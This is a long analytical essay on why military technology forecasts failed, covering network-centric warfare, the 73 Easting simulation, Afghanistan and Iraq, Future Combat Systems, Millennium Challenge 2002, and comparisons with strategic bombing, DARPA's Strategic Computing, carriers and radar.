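Malkasian's *Long-term Implications of Gulf War on US Strategy and Concepts* describes how the air campaigns in Bosnia and Kosovo strengthened the belief that the United States could achieve its goals largely from the air, even though substantial local armies were fighting on the ground in both places. American strategists did not see the 1993 failure in Somalia mainly as a warning about the limits of technology.

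In 1996 the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued *Joint Vision 2010*, which promised that by 2010 American forces would no longer need to mass troops, because superior information would let them mass their effects instead. In 1997 the Air Force claimed that in the first quarter of the twenty-first century it would be able to find and target "anything of consequence" that moved on the earth's surface.

Admiral William Owens made the boldest version of the claim. As vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs from 1994 to 1996, he promoted a "system of systems" that would join sensors, communications and precision weapons. In *Lifting the Fog of War* (2000), he argued that the technology could give a commander a nearly complete, continuous view of everything important on a battlefield about 200 miles on each side. The Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz had treated a commander's uncertainty, usually called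 the "fog of war", as a permanent part of war, but Owens thought technology could remove most of it.

### Testing the reading of 1991

Biddle used the Air Force's commissioned history of the Gulf War's air campaign and a minute-by-minute reconstruction of one battle, 73 Easting, which was named after a map line in the desert. The first commentators on the war did not have either source.

The history showed that a large Iraqi army survived the bombing, with about 2,000 tanks and 2,100 other armoured vehicles. The Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, had lost less than a quarter of its tanks, and many of its units fought back. On Biddle's lowest estimate, 600 tanks actively resisted.

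Better American tanks could not explain the result either. The Marines mostly used tanks of 1960s design, without modern armour or the thermal sights that show heat sources through darkness and dust. Yet they lost fewer tanks than the Army did. At the Army's training centre in California, American units in the newest M1A1 tanks routinely lost mock battles against a skilled opposing force that simulated the Soviet-built T-72, the Republican Guard's main tank.

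At 73 Easting, on 26 February 1991, one American troop of nine M1A1 tanks and twelve Bradley armoured vehicles came through a sandstorm and met a Republican Guard brigade in defensive positions. The troop destroyed 37 tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. In the whole engagement, the Iraqis lost 113 armoured vehicles, and the Americans lost one Bradley and one soldier to enemy fire.

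The Iraqis had made elementary mistakes. They had piled loose sand around their vehicles instead of digging them into the ground. The piles could not stop a tank round, and on a flat plain they showed the Americans where to aim. The Iraqis laid hardly any mines and barely used their artillery. Their forward observers sent no warning, so many crews were out of their tanks when the shooting started. Some mistook the first explosions for another air raid and ran for the shelters.

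The Institute for Defense Analyses and the Army had built a computer simulation of the battle. Biddle used it to change one thing at a time, focusing on two of the Iraqi errors (bad positions and no warning) and two American advantages (thermal sights and control of the air).

| Simulated battle | American vehicles lost, out of 68 |
|---|---|
| As fought, with both Iraqi errors and both American advantages | 2 |
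| Iraqis dig in properly and receive warning | almost 50 |
| Iraqis dig in properly but receive no warning | 5 |
| Iraqis receive warning but do not dig in | about 2 |
| Both errors, Americans without thermal sights | 16 |
| Iraqis receive warning but do not dig in, Americans without thermal sights | 39 |
| Both errors, Americans without thermal sights or control of the air | 40 |
| Both errors and both advantages, but the Americans arrive strung out | more than 25 |

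If the Iraqis corrected both errors, the Americans lost about 25 times as many vehicles with the same technology. Thermal sights can detect tanks at long range, but only if the tanks are exposed. A tank hidden below ground level comes up to fire only when its own crew sees a target, so the fight takes place at short range, where the better sight gives no advantage.

Biddle concluded that the result came from new technology interacting with a large difference in skill, and that neither would have produced it alone. New weapons had made mistakes more damaging, so they would widen the gap between competent and incompetent armies but change little between two competent ones. He expected the results of future wars to vary more, and did not expect a new pattern of quick victories with few losses.

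The table supports sceptics less than this conclusion suggests. Correcting either error alone saved the Iraqis almost nothing, so the defenders had to do nearly everything right to avoid disaster, and few armies can. In Biddle's simulation, the "error-free" Iraqis also had crews as good as the American ones in every other respect. Technology that makes ordinary incompetence fatal is a large change, even if it does not decide wars by itself. The experiment is also based on a single desert battle.

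Other analysts explained the low losses differently. The political scientist John Mueller emphasised the Iraqis' poor morale in *The Perfect Enemy*. War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, gives most weight to the sustained bombing of the Iraqi army. Daryl Press argued that either American skill or technology was enough to win, so neither was essential. Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts stressed "situation awareness", meaning that coalition crews understood what was happening around them and the Iraqis did not.

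In *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, Biddle (1997) replied that Press had explained why the victory was one-sided, as many earlier victories had been, but not its unprecedentedly low loss rate. Press had also cited a battle at Wadi al-Batin as evidence that the M1A1 tank was nearly invulnerable. Biddle pointed out that Iraqi crews had knocked out four M1A1s there despite being poor shots.

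His argument seems stronger, because it explains why Marines in old tanks did so well and why the same new tanks lost to good opponents in California. Mahnken and Watts's explanation is harder to dismiss, and it is closest to what advocates of networks believed. But the Iraqis at 73 Easting could have fixed their lack of awareness with a one-word radio message, or by agreeing beforehand to treat an observer's silence as an alarm.

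The General Accounting Office (GAO) examined the air campaign for Congress, publishing an unclassified summary in 1996 and most of the full study in 1997 as *Operation Desert Storm*. The Air Force and the manufacturer had reported that 80 percent of the bombs dropped by the F-117 stealth aircraft hit their targets. The auditors found evidence for only 41 to 60 percent, which they still called highly effective. The Pentagon and its contractors had also claimed that laser guidance meant one bomb for one target. But on average, aircraft dropped 11 tons of guided bombs and 44 tons of unguided ones on each target they destroyed.

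Some of those targets were large sites with many buildings, so one bomb each was never a realistic standard. The sensor finding matters more for the networked force. Cloud, smoke, dust, humidity and altitude degraded or disabled sensors that the Pentagon had described as able to work in bad weather. GAO also warned that the war's unusual conditions limited the lessons to be drawn from it.

The GAO's 1996 summary infuriated the Air Force's supporters. *GAO Launches a Dud*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, said it was hard to imagine worse military advice, and objected that the summary made stealth aircraft and guided bombs look no better than older, cheaper systems. But the auditors had called the war perhaps the most successful that the United States fought in the twentieth century, and said that the performance of some advanced weapons may well have been unprecedented. Their data showed that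 the weapons were a real advance but that their makers had oversold them.

### The argument of 1998

The theory that a network would complete this advance came from the Navy. Arthur Cebrowski was a vice admiral and John Garstka a technical adviser to the Joint Staff when they published Cebrowski and Garstka (1998), in *Network Centric Warfare*, an article in the January issue of the US Naval Institute's *Proceedings*. Their argument ran in six steps:

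1. Information technology had changed how firms compete. Retailers such as Wal-Mart, which linked its shop tills to its suppliers, had pulled far ahead of rivals that did not.
2. A network gains value faster than it gains members. They cited Metcalfe's law, named after the engineer Robert Metcalfe, which puts a network's value in proportion to the square of the number of its nodes, meaning the people or machines connected to it.
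3. Armed forces should therefore stop treating each ship, aircraft or tank as a separate fighting unit, and link them in three grids. One grid would hold the sensors, one would carry and process information, and one would control the weapons.
4. Everyone would then share one picture of the battle. Commanders could turn better information into action faster than the enemy could respond, which the authors called "speed of command".
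5. Units that shared the picture and knew their commander's intention could organise themselves from the bottom up, without waiting for detailed orders. This was "self-synchronisation".
6. Acting so fast would "lock out" the enemy by closing off each of his options before he could use it, as a dominant product locks rivals out of a market. He would give up, or never start.

Under the theory, destroying half of something important to the enemy at the outset would also destroy his strategy and so stop the war. The claim in the first five steps, that the force would become more efficient, is modest and plausible. Only the sixth predicts a decisive effect, and it resembles Douhet's idea that a fast enough opening blow would make further fighting pointless.

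Alberts, Garstka and Stein were more careful in *Network Centric Warfare*, a Pentagon book first published in 1999. They called the concept "far more a state of mind than a concrete reality", said that nobody was yet an expert on it, and listed as a myth the belief that it would change the nature of warfare. They stressed that the gain would come from people working together differently, and that buying equipment was only part of the job. One of their examples was the Battle of Britain, where radar helped because the RAF had built a new command system around it.

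### Links and combat power

Metcalfe's law counts possible connections. In a network of *n* nodes, each can link to *n* − 1 others, and dividing by two avoids counting every pair twice:

possible links = *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2

Ten nodes have 10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45 possible links, and a hundred nodes have 100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950, which is 110 times as many. This does not show that the larger force fights 110 times as well, or even far more than ten times as well.

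A simple example shows what is wrong with that. Suppose ten ships with one missile each face ten targets, and every missile destroys the target it is fired at. If the ships cannot communicate, each captain picks a target at random, some pick the same one, and on average they destroy about 6.5 targets. If they can communicate, they divide up the targets and destroy all ten, a gain of 54 percent. With 100 ships and 100 targets, they destroy about 63 on average without links and all 100 with them, a gain of 58 percent. The larger fleet has 110 times as many links, but its gain is only four percentage points higher, because the network prevents wasted missiles but does not add any.

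Real networks can do more than share out targets. The Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability, for example, let a ship fire at a missile or aircraft that only another ship's radar could detect, which extended its reach. But this gain is also limited by the range of the weapons and the quality of the radar.

Most of the 4,950 links would also carry nothing useful, since a fuel truck and a submarine seldom need each other's data. In 2006 Bob Briscoe, Andrew Odlyzko and Benjamin Tilly argued in *IEEE Spectrum* that Metcalfe's law overstates the value even of commercial networks, because it treats all connections as equally valuable. They proposed that value grows as *n* log *n* instead, so going from 10 nodes to 100 would multiply it by 20.

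Adding links to a network also adds complexity, just as adding rules to an expert system created more possible conflicts. T. X. Hammes, a Marine colonel, made a similar point in *War Isn't A Rational Business*, his reply to Cebrowski and Garstka. They had argued that a network's power grows with the square of the number of nodes, and Hammes suggested that anyone who managed such systems would add that its complexity grows with the cube. Going from 10 nodes to 100 would then make the network 100 times as powerful and 1,000 times as complicated. Hammes had no more evidence for the cube than Cebrowski and Garstka had for applying the square to war, and his joke was perhaps meant to show this.

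### What critics said before the wars

Hammes's more serious objection was that a business can lock out a rival because both want the same customers, but an enemy can decline to compete. When Saddam Hussein faced overwhelming force in the early 1998 crisis over weapons inspections, he dispersed his troops to absorb an attack and took the dispute to the United Nations, where American speed of command was no help. Israel had reacted faster than its opponents in Lebanon and in the Palestinian uprising, but they waited until Israelis tired of the fight.

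He also thought the three grids formed a chain, so an enemy needed to defeat only one of them. In Mogadishu in 1993, Somali fighters mixed with civilians, and American sensors could not tell them apart. The Americans did not know that the militia had brought large numbers of rocket-propelled grenades into the city, while the Somalis knew where the Americans were based and which routes they would take.

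Michael O'Hanlon, a defence analyst, reported in Brookings' *Beware the “RMA’nia!”* that about 60 mortars fired on American forces during the Somali operation, and that the Americans found and destroyed about two of them in time. He argued that computers and communications were improving much faster than the sensors that supplied their data. He concluded that the Air Force's claim about finding anything on earth might hold for tanks and ships, but not for soldiers in a crowd or a mortar in a truck.

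Critics inside the Navy raised practical objections. In an article from a laboratory that studied the concept for the Navy in 1997 and 1998, Sinex noted that the concept's advocates had not fully explained how to build or operate such a system, or whether there would be one network or several. Kamradt and MacDonald (1998), in *The Implications of Network-Centric Warfare for United States and Multinational Military Operations*, a Naval War College paper, expected slow and expensive progress because software became more costly per line as it grew. They judged the idea's overall potential "probably overstated". The change was also smaller than it sounded, because naval officers had long delegated authority and shared radar data.

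Kamradt and MacDonald also warned that a force trained and equipped to expect nearly perfect information would meet disaster if it did not get it, while a force that expected chaos could treat any information it got as a bonus. Hammes made the same argument, which applies however good the network turns out to be, because expecting too much information does more harm than expecting too little.

### Afghanistan, 2001-02

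The United States attacked the Taliban government of Afghanistan on 7 October 2001, after the terrorist attacks of 11 September. A few hundred American special forces soldiers and intelligence officers joined Afghan militias, found Taliban positions, and called in aircraft with guided bombs. Kabul fell in mid-November and Kandahar, the Taliban's home city, in early December.

This looked much like what the theory had promised. Small, scattered ground teams acted as sensors for bombers that had taken off thousands of miles away. Drones could now watch one place for hours, and the Predator could fire missiles at targets it found.

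Krepinevich was impressed, but he wrote in *Issues in Science and Technology* that in 1972 small numbers of American advisers with air power had already helped the South Vietnamese army stop a major offensive by the North Vietnamese, a much more formidable enemy than the Taliban. The Americans relied on ordinary radios and mostly unguided bombs.

The Taliban's al Qaeda allies also learned quickly. In March 2002, before attacking fighters in the Shah-i-Kot valley in Operation Anaconda, American commanders trained every surveillance system they had on an area of about ten kilometres by ten. Stephen Biddle, who studied the campaign for the Army War College that year, found that the Americans had located fewer than half of the al Qaeda positions before soldiers walked into them. Owens had promised a clear view of a battlefield roughly a thousand times that size. The fighters had dug in under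 rock, covered their positions and kept still, much as the simulated Iraqis did in the version of 73 Easting in which the Americans lost the most vehicles.

American forces stayed in Afghanistan for almost twenty years. About 100,000 American troops were there in 2010, the year by which massed forces were supposed to be unnecessary. The Taliban retook Kabul in August 2021.

### Iraq, from 2003

The invasion of Iraq began on 20 March 2003, and American troops were in central Baghdad by 9 April. The attacking force was far smaller than in 1991. Most of its units could see the positions of friendly vehicles on a screen, which helped prevent collisions and accidental shootings.

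The screens were much worse at showing the enemy. On 2 April a battalion of about 1,000 soldiers under Lieutenant Colonel Ernest Marcone captured a bridge over the Euphrates on the main route to Baghdad. He told the magazine *Technology Review* the following year that he had received almost no information about who was defending it. The one report he got warned of a single Iraqi brigade, but three attacked during the night, with dozens of tanks and between 5,000 and 10,000 men. Higher headquarters had good pictures of the battlefield, but units on the move often went out of range of the antennas that carried the data.

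Marcone's battalion had better tanks, better training and air support, and it easily beat a clumsy opponent even though the network had failed. The episode fits Biddle's account of 1991 better than Cebrowski's account of the future.

Cebrowski, by then director of the Pentagon's Office of Force Transformation, called the progress evident in Afghanistan and Iraq "most encouraging" in his foreword to the office's *The Implementation of Network-Centric Warfare*. In an April 2004 interview, published by Route Fifty as *Net-centric approach proven in Iraq*, Garstka said that his team had six case studies under way or nearly finished and that the incomplete findings reinforced the theory. That month, Marines were fighting insurgents in Fallujah and Shia militias were rising in cities across the south.

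The insurgents fought the way Hammes said an enemy would. They wore no uniforms, lived among civilians and buried bombs beside roads. Sensors built to find tanks could not pick out a man with a mobile phone waiting for a convoy. About 140 American service members died between the start of the invasion and 1 May 2003, when President Bush announced that major combat was over. More than 4,000 died between then and the American withdrawal in December 2011.

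The American special operations units hunting al Qaeda in Iraq did build a network that worked against insurgents. Their commander, General Stanley McChrystal, connected them to intelligence agencies in a daily video conference of thousands of people, and let junior officers launch raids without waiting for his approval. By his account in *Team of Teams* (2015), raids rose from 18 a month in August 2004 to 300 a month two years later. This is self-synchronisation almost as Cebrowski and Garstka described it, and the rise in tempo is the best evidence for their first five steps.

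Yet sectarian violence in Iraq kept getting worse during those two years. It fell after 2007, when more American troops arrived and many Sunni tribes changed sides. Historians still argue about how much each contributed, and the raids surely helped. But the enemy kept fighting for years while losing hundreds of men a month to fast, networked raids, so the raids did not lock them out.

### Future Combat Systems

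The US Army committed itself to the theory more than any other service, because it designed its vehicles around the theory. In 1999 General Eric Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff, wanted to be able to put a combat brigade anywhere in the world within 96 hours. An M1 tank weighs nearly 70 tons, and a C-130 transport aircraft can carry only about 20. The Future Combat Systems program was to replace much of the Army's heavy equipment with new vehicles light enough to fly in a C-130, along with drones, ground robots and sensors, all on one network.

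A 20-ton vehicle cannot carry the armour of a 70-ton tank, so the design relied on information to make up the difference. Crews were expected to know where the enemy was, stay out of its range and destroy it from a distance. The Army described this as "see first, understand first, act first". Kamradt and MacDonald had warned against this dependence on information five years before development began in 2003.

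The vehicles grew heavier as engineers added protection, until they approached 30 tons and were too heavy for the aircraft that had set their weight limit. Congress's auditors found that the software estimate had grown from about 34 million lines of code to about 95 million. The Army's estimate of the total cost rose from about $92 billion in 2003 to more than $160 billion in 2006, and independent Pentagon estimates passed $200 billion.

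The war in Iraq undermined the premise while the Army was still designing the vehicles. Roadside bombs exploded within a metre or two of a vehicle, often underneath it, and the crew usually did not know they were there. The Army needed thick armour and hulls shaped to deflect a blast, and it was buying thousands of heavy vehicles with both. In April 2009 Robert Gates, the defence secretary, announced he would end the vehicle program. He said the design, which relied on information in place of armour, did not adequately reflect the lessons of close combat in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Pentagon cancelled all of Future Combat Systems in June, after the Army had spent close to $20 billion.

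The Army never fielded the full network, so its defenders can correctly say that it was never tested. But the war in Iraq did test the premise about armour. American forces there already had more drones, sensors and communications than any army before them, and they still could not detect most of the bombs. The program also failed because the Army, like the managers of Strategic Computing, had set deadlines for technology that did not yet exist and made every part of the program depend on the others.

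### What did change

The advocates were right about precision. According to Krepinevich, 7 percent of the bombs dropped on Iraq in 1991 were guided. The share was about 30 percent in Kosovo in 1999, about 60 percent in Afghanistan, and 70 percent in Iraq in 2003. In 1991 planners took several days to draw up the daily list of air targets, and someone had to fly it out to the aircraft carriers because the Navy's communications did not match the Air Force's. In 2003 American forces sometimes attacked a target within hours of finding it, and in one case within minutes, when American intelligence believed Saddam was in a Baghdad restaurant.

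Drones changed operations at least as much. In 1991 they were used for little beyond reconnaissance and artillery spotting. Within about fifteen years commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan regarded them as essential, and other countries and armed groups have since bought or built them in huge numbers, most visibly in Ukraine. American special forces went from an afterthought in 1991 to leading the 2001 campaign in Afghanistan. A fair test of the theory has to count these changes, which came about partly because people like Marshall, Owens and Cebrowski argued for them.

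Krepinevich accepted all of this but still denied that the revolution had happened. He wrote that a military revolution brings in a new kind of war, so getting better at winning the existing kind was not enough. In his view, both campaigns mostly belonged to the kind of war that had prevailed since the early days of the Second World War, and the Iraqi army of 2003, with its old tanks and no air support, was a weaker opponent than the German army of 1940.

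He thought the real test would come from opponents who used the new technology themselves. Small states with ballistic and cruise missiles might destroy the airfields and ports on which American forces depended. Missiles, mines and submarines might close narrow seas such as the Persian Gulf. In an American exercise in 2002, the side playing a minor opponent had damaged or sunk more than a dozen ships. He gave the Army and Navy some credit for preparing lighter, dispersed, networked forces to meet these threats, though the Army's effort was Future Combat Systems. He found it curious that the Pentagon was doing so little about long-range strike aircraft, which would not need the threatened airfields.

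Calling a military revolution "unfinished" can make the claim impossible to refute, since any disappointing war can be dismissed as too early. Krepinevich avoided this problem better than most because he specified the kind of enemy and threat that would test his claim. Neither the Taliban nor Saddam Hussein was that kind of enemy, so the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq do not refute his version of the revolution. They are strong evidence against Cebrowski and Garstka's version, in which a faster and better-informed force leaves its opponent no option except to stop.

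## Why did the three forecasts fail?

Five causes recur in the histories of these forecasts. The forecasters drew conclusions that their limited evidence couldn't support. Opponents adapted. Planners measured progress by a proxy that was easier to count than the outcome they cared about. One lagging component, which Hughes called a reverse salient, held back everything that depended on it. And some institution's budget or independence depended on the forecast.

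| Cause | Strategic bombing | Strategic Computing | Network-centric warfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin evidence | Yes: a few raids in 1917-18 | Yes: expert systems that each handled one narrow subject | Yes: one desert war and an analogy with retailers |
| Opponents who adapt | Yes: radar, dispersal, repair | No: the planned machines never faced an enemy | Yes: fighters who hid among rocks or civilians |
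| Progress measured by a proxy | Yes: tons of bombs and "moral effect" | Yes for the vehicle, no for speech recognition | Yes: links, tempo and speed of planning |
| A lagging component | Partly: night navigation and escort range, which caught up by 1944 | Yes: vision and general expert systems, which did not catch up | Partly: sensors that could find tanks but not people |
| An institution that needed the forecast | Yes in Britain, where the RAF's independence was at stake | Partly: the program's money depended on it, but DARPA's survival did not | Partly: one new command had the job of proving the idea |

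Adaptive opponents and lagging components help explain why the forecasts were false, while the other three causes help explain why capable people believed them for so long. Adaptation cannot explain all three failures, because Strategic Computing failed without an enemy countering it.

### Evidence from favourable cases

In all three cases the forecasters relied on thin evidence from conditions that suited the technology, and they treated a best-case result as typical. In 1917 London had too few guns and fighters and a poor warning system. MYCIN dealt with a medical subject that specialists could reduce to rules. The Iraqi tank crews of 1991 had no warning and sat behind piles of loose sand.

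The RAF's peacetime operations made this worse. After 1918 it took over much of the policing of the British Empire, bombing rebellious tribes in the Middle East and on the Indian frontier. This "air control" was cheaper than sending troops. *The Development of Royal Air Force Strategic Bombing Doctrine between the Wars* (Robertson, 1998) presents it as an argument the RAF used in budget fights, which officers came to mistake for a lesson about war. Nearly all of the RAF's later senior commanders served in air control. They learned to fly and bomb there without facing enemy fighters, because the tribes had no aircraft.

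In August 1919 Hugh Trenchard wrote that the First World War had ended too early for anyone to draw sure conclusions about independent air operations. The army and navy then spent years trying to abolish the RAF, which could justify a separate existence only if bombers could do something that armies and fleets could not. Robertson finds that Trenchard's claims for the bomber grew more extreme as he defended his service.

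Independence gave British airmen a motive to believe in the knockout blow, but it did not oblige them to. Germany's air force was also an independent service, and by 1939 it mostly planned to support the army.

### The surveys after the Armistice

The British had evidence about bombing from Germany as well as London. Between July 1916 and November 1918 their airmen bombed Germany from bases in France, and immediately after the Armistice RAF intelligence officers went to examine the effects. Their findings filled seven volumes. The United States Air Service carried out a separate survey.

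Williams (1999), in *Biplanes and Bombsights*, compared these records with the Air Ministry's classified evaluation of January 1920, which the Ministry said was based on the RAF's own field reports. He found that the Ministry had greatly overstated the results and understated the losses of crews and aircraft. Bad weather, poor equipment, half-trained crews and German defences had reduced the damage. The RAF's surveyors had no obvious reason to understate their own service's results, so their evidence is hard to dismiss.

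The wartime reports had the same bias. Trenchard commanded the bombers from June 1918, and his headquarters staff wrote all the summaries of what the bombers achieved. The official history of the air war later repeated the favourable verdict, and most historians followed it. Williams calls the 1920 evaluation part of a campaign to keep the RAF independent.

In his despatch on the campaign, Trenchard put the effect of bombing on morale at twenty times its material effect. No one had measured either effect, and there is no obvious unit for doing so. A survey that found a factory still standing therefore could not disprove his claim, since he could say that the bombing had frightened the workers.

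Britain's allies did not share this preoccupation with morale. The French air staff, planning joint raids with the British navy's airmen in 1916, listed the most important industrial areas in Germany and asked which ones their aircraft could reach and bomb repeatedly. This ruled out Mannheim, Mainz and Cologne and left the iron district of the Saar, Lorraine and Luxembourg, which made nearly half of Germany's steel. The plan could still fail, and the navy's wing never exceeded half its intended strength of 100 aircraft, but an observer could have checked the results by seeing whether the furnaces were still working.

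Williams thinks the RAF would probably have understood how weather, navigation and aiming would limit a bombing campaign if it had analysed its own files. It did very little of this between the wars, and the Air Staff instead based its casualty multipliers on German raids on London.

### Exercises and demonstrations

Between 1927 and 1935 the RAF ran a series of large air exercises, officially to test the defence of Britain. The Air Staff read the results as confirming its belief that the best defence was to attack. According to Robertson, the exercises had many design flaws, and the interpretation of the results had even more. He adds that full-scale exercises are rare and expensive, and that armed forces more often use them to confirm a theory than to test one. Smaller trials, each designed to answer a single question, would have been more useful.

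The two most important questions were whether bombers could reach the target area intact and whether they could then hit the target. The official historians of the bomber offensive judged that the RAF neglected both problems until two years before the war, and even then made no real attempt to solve them with realistic exercises.

The results that did exist were poor. Max Hastings, in *Bomber Command* (1979), reports that 478 crews got lost on exercises over England in two years in the late 1930s and had to make forced landings. In one aiming trial, crews reportedly spent a week bombing thirty old aircraft parked inside a circle 1,000 yards across. They wrecked thirteen and missed eleven altogether, even though they faced no enemy fire. These figures should have worried a service that expected its crews to find factories in Germany, at night if necessary, but the Air Ministry went on planning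 for accurate bombing until the Butt Report of 1941.

The RAF also selected its staff officers partly for agreement with its doctrine. The examination for Staff College candidates regularly asked what policy an air force should follow, and reports on the examination show that the examiners wanted one answer, an offensive against enemy morale. Officers who doubted this policy were less likely to reach posts where they could have ordered better trials.

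DARPA's managers scheduled demonstrations of the Autonomous Land Vehicle because they wanted public successes that would keep Congress funding the program. Builders choose the date and route of a demonstration, so it can show that a machine works once but gives little idea of how often it fails elsewhere. The pressure to prepare for these events also slowed the research on vision, and the events concealed how slow it was.

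The program's speech researchers had much the same need for money, but they faced yearly tests and met their targets. Dependence on Congress therefore did not force DARPA to judge its work by demonstrations. Testing may not explain the speech researchers' success, because speech may simply have been the easier problem.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

The most elaborate test of the networked force was Millennium Challenge, an exercise held from 24 July to 15 August 2002, between the fall of Kabul and the invasion of Iraq. Congress ordered it, and Joint Forces Command, the headquarters that developed new ways for the American services to fight together, ran it. It cost $250 million and involved 13,500 people. Real troops trained at nine sites while other participants fought on computers at 17 more, using 42 linked simulation models.

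The war game was meant to test new concepts of network-centric warfare, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments War Game Raises Questions* (2002). The command called this approach "rapid decisive operations". *Millennium Challenge 2002* (Myers, 2002), an article by one of the command's analysts, sets out the hypothesis. A better-organised headquarters would analyse the enemy as a system of connected parts and use every kind of national power against him, including diplomacy and economic pressure. The American forces of 2007 would then defeat a determined enemy rapidly and decisively.

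Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded the enemy side as a rogue general in a Persian Gulf state resembling Iran or Iraq. General William Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, said publicly that Van Riper would have free play and a chance to win.

*Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), which the Pentagon kept secret until 2024, gives Van Riper's account of the exercise. The control group, which ran the exercise, limited his forces even before the fighting began. It moved the American fleet into the Gulf unopposed, though he had wanted to lay mines and fire missiles from merchant ships. His forces could not start a significant attack between nine at night and nine in the morning. The American side fired 117 missiles to defend against ballistic missiles. Only one of the types it used was designed for that job, and the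 first 50 of that type were not due until 2008.

On 25 July the Americans and their regional partners sent him an ultimatum that expired two days later. He concluded that they meant to attack regardless of what he did, so he struck first. To avoid using radio for his preparations, he sent sensitive orders by courier and his airfield towers signalled with flashing lights. The day before the attack, about two-thirds of the planned number of aircraft rehearsed it over land, and the Americans did not react. In a summary of 15 July, American intelligence had already noted that his side seemed to be practising simultaneous air and missile strikes on a valuable ship.

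Missiles and aircraft overwhelmed the fleet's defences. In the Washington Post article *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, Jones puts the loss at nineteen ships, including the aircraft carrier, in about ten minutes. The control group reduced this to four ships destroyed, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. According to Van Riper's report, the group chose that number by asking how few losses would let the American side carry on. The exercise then resumed with most of the fleet afloat.

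Kernan defended the decision at a press conference on 17 September, transcribed as *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He said that Millennium Challenge was mainly an experiment, but Van Riper had treated it as an exercise. Real troops were waiting, and the transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours. If Van Riper had contaminated the landing areas with chemical weapons, a real commander would have waited or gone elsewhere, but Kernan could do neither.

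He also questioned the sinking itself. The real ships had to use narrow training lanes near the American coast, and the simulation copied their positions, so ships that would normally have fought from beyond the horizon appeared just off the enemy's shore at about the moment Van Riper attacked. Technicians had also switched off the ships' simulated self-defence systems because the systems were firing at simulated civilian traffic.

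These objections make the sinking weak evidence of how a real fleet would have fared. Van Riper's report answers part of the second one. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience of surface warfare had assessed the damage ship by ship. When the players learned that the models had wrongly stopped American missiles from shooting down air-launched weapons, he removed every hit by such weapons. That saved only the cruiser *Antietam*. But the correction left the fleet's position unchanged, inside the horizon rather than beyond it.

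Kernan's defence of the restart is good, because if the game had ended on its fourth day, 13,500 people would have gone home having tested almost nothing. Micah Zenko, who has written a book on war games, makes a point similar to Jones's, though he calls Van Riper's specific criticisms "devastating".

The later interventions are harder to defend. From 29 July the exercise director gave orders directly to Van Riper's forces, and Van Riper gave up command. The control group had some of his air defences switched on for American strikes and others switched off so that the airborne landing could proceed. When the American side could not assemble a strong enough force to attack four islands, the group told the defenders of two of them to surrender. American sensors could not find the enemy general in the simulation, so the group supplied his location every day from 5 August until his scheduled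 death on 9 August.

Van Riper was not a neutral witness. Kernan called him controversial and said he had recruited him for that reason. But Van Riper's report reproduces the control group's messages, and Kernan conceded that some of the exercise was scripted. He said that in one forced raid the organisers cared less about whether the American commander won than about how he planned it. Millennium Challenge therefore tested a proxy again, which was whether linked headquarters could plan quickly. By Kernan's account they could, but the exercise did not test whether quick planning would defeat an enemy who was trying to win.

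Kernan reported that two of his four main concepts were unready, including the methods for analysing the enemy and predicting its reactions. This was a negative finding about two of the three elements in the hypothesis. Yet the command's analysis plan, as Van Riper quotes it, had defined success as "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of rapid decisive operations, none of which would have meant giving up the idea. Myers concluded that American forces could not yet fight this way on the scale desired, but would be able to within the decade if the Pentagon adopted the command's recommendations. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* called the exercise the most extensive and realistic assessment of its concepts to date.

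### The same causes in forecasts that came true

A cause that is as common among successful forecasts as among failed ones cannot explain much about the failures. Aircraft carriers and radar are useful comparisons because they came from the same period as the bombing theories and did most of what their advocates predicted.

The early evidence for carriers was at least as thin as the evidence for bombing. In July 1918 seven British fighters took off from HMS *Furious* and destroyed two airships in their sheds at Tondern. The US Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics, founded in 1921, owed its budget to the belief that aircraft would matter at sea. The aircraft of the 1920s were a lagging component, with too little range and lifting power to threaten a battleship under way. Japan responded by building its own carriers. Because the US was at peace, the navy had to rely on proxies, namely umpires' rulings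 in mock battles.

All five causes were therefore present, yet by 1942 carriers had replaced battleships at the centre of the Pacific fleets. The navy differed in how it used its mock battles. In the exercise of January 1929, USS *Saratoga* slipped around the defending fleet and launched an attack that, the umpires ruled, destroyed the locks of the Panama Canal. They also ruled that the defenders sank *Saratoga* later that day. Naval officers had to consider both results. Thomas Hone, Norman Friedman and Mark Mandeles argue in *American & British Aircraft Carrier Development, 1919-1941* (1999) that American carriers improved because war games ashore, exercises at sea and aircraft design kept correcting one another.

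Radar began with even less. In February 1935 Robert Watson-Watt's team used a BBC transmitter near Daventry to detect a single bomber about eight miles away. Dowding had insisted on a demonstration before he would pay for more. This early test resembles that of DARPA's vehicle on its empty road. But in an air exercise in September 1936 the new equipment performed very badly. Henry Tizard, who chaired the committee behind the project and was one of its strongest supporters, warned Watson-Watt that he would have to advise against building more stations unless the results improved soon. The results improved in 1937, and the government approved a chain of stations around the coast.

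Tizard had also arranged for RAF pilots to practise interceptions with simulated radar reports before real ones were available. The trials exposed the next likely reverse salient, turning a report into directions for a pilot, while there was still time to work on it.

Two successes picked with hindsight are a small sample, but they weaken the case that thin evidence and interested institutions explain the failures. Both are probably normal at the start of any military technology. The failures stand out more for how their backers handled bad results. Tizard was prepared to stop in that case, but the Air Ministry glossed over its survey findings, DARPA's contractor tuned its software to the test track, and Joint Forces Command scripted the enemy's moves.

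The forecasters' character does not explain all of this. Radar's advocates promised to detect aircraft, which anybody could check. Douhet promised that bombed civilians would make their government surrender, and Cebrowski and Garstka promised that an outpaced enemy would give up. No peacetime trial can settle either claim. Better trials could have shown the RAF that its crews would miss, but not how Germans would behave when bombed.

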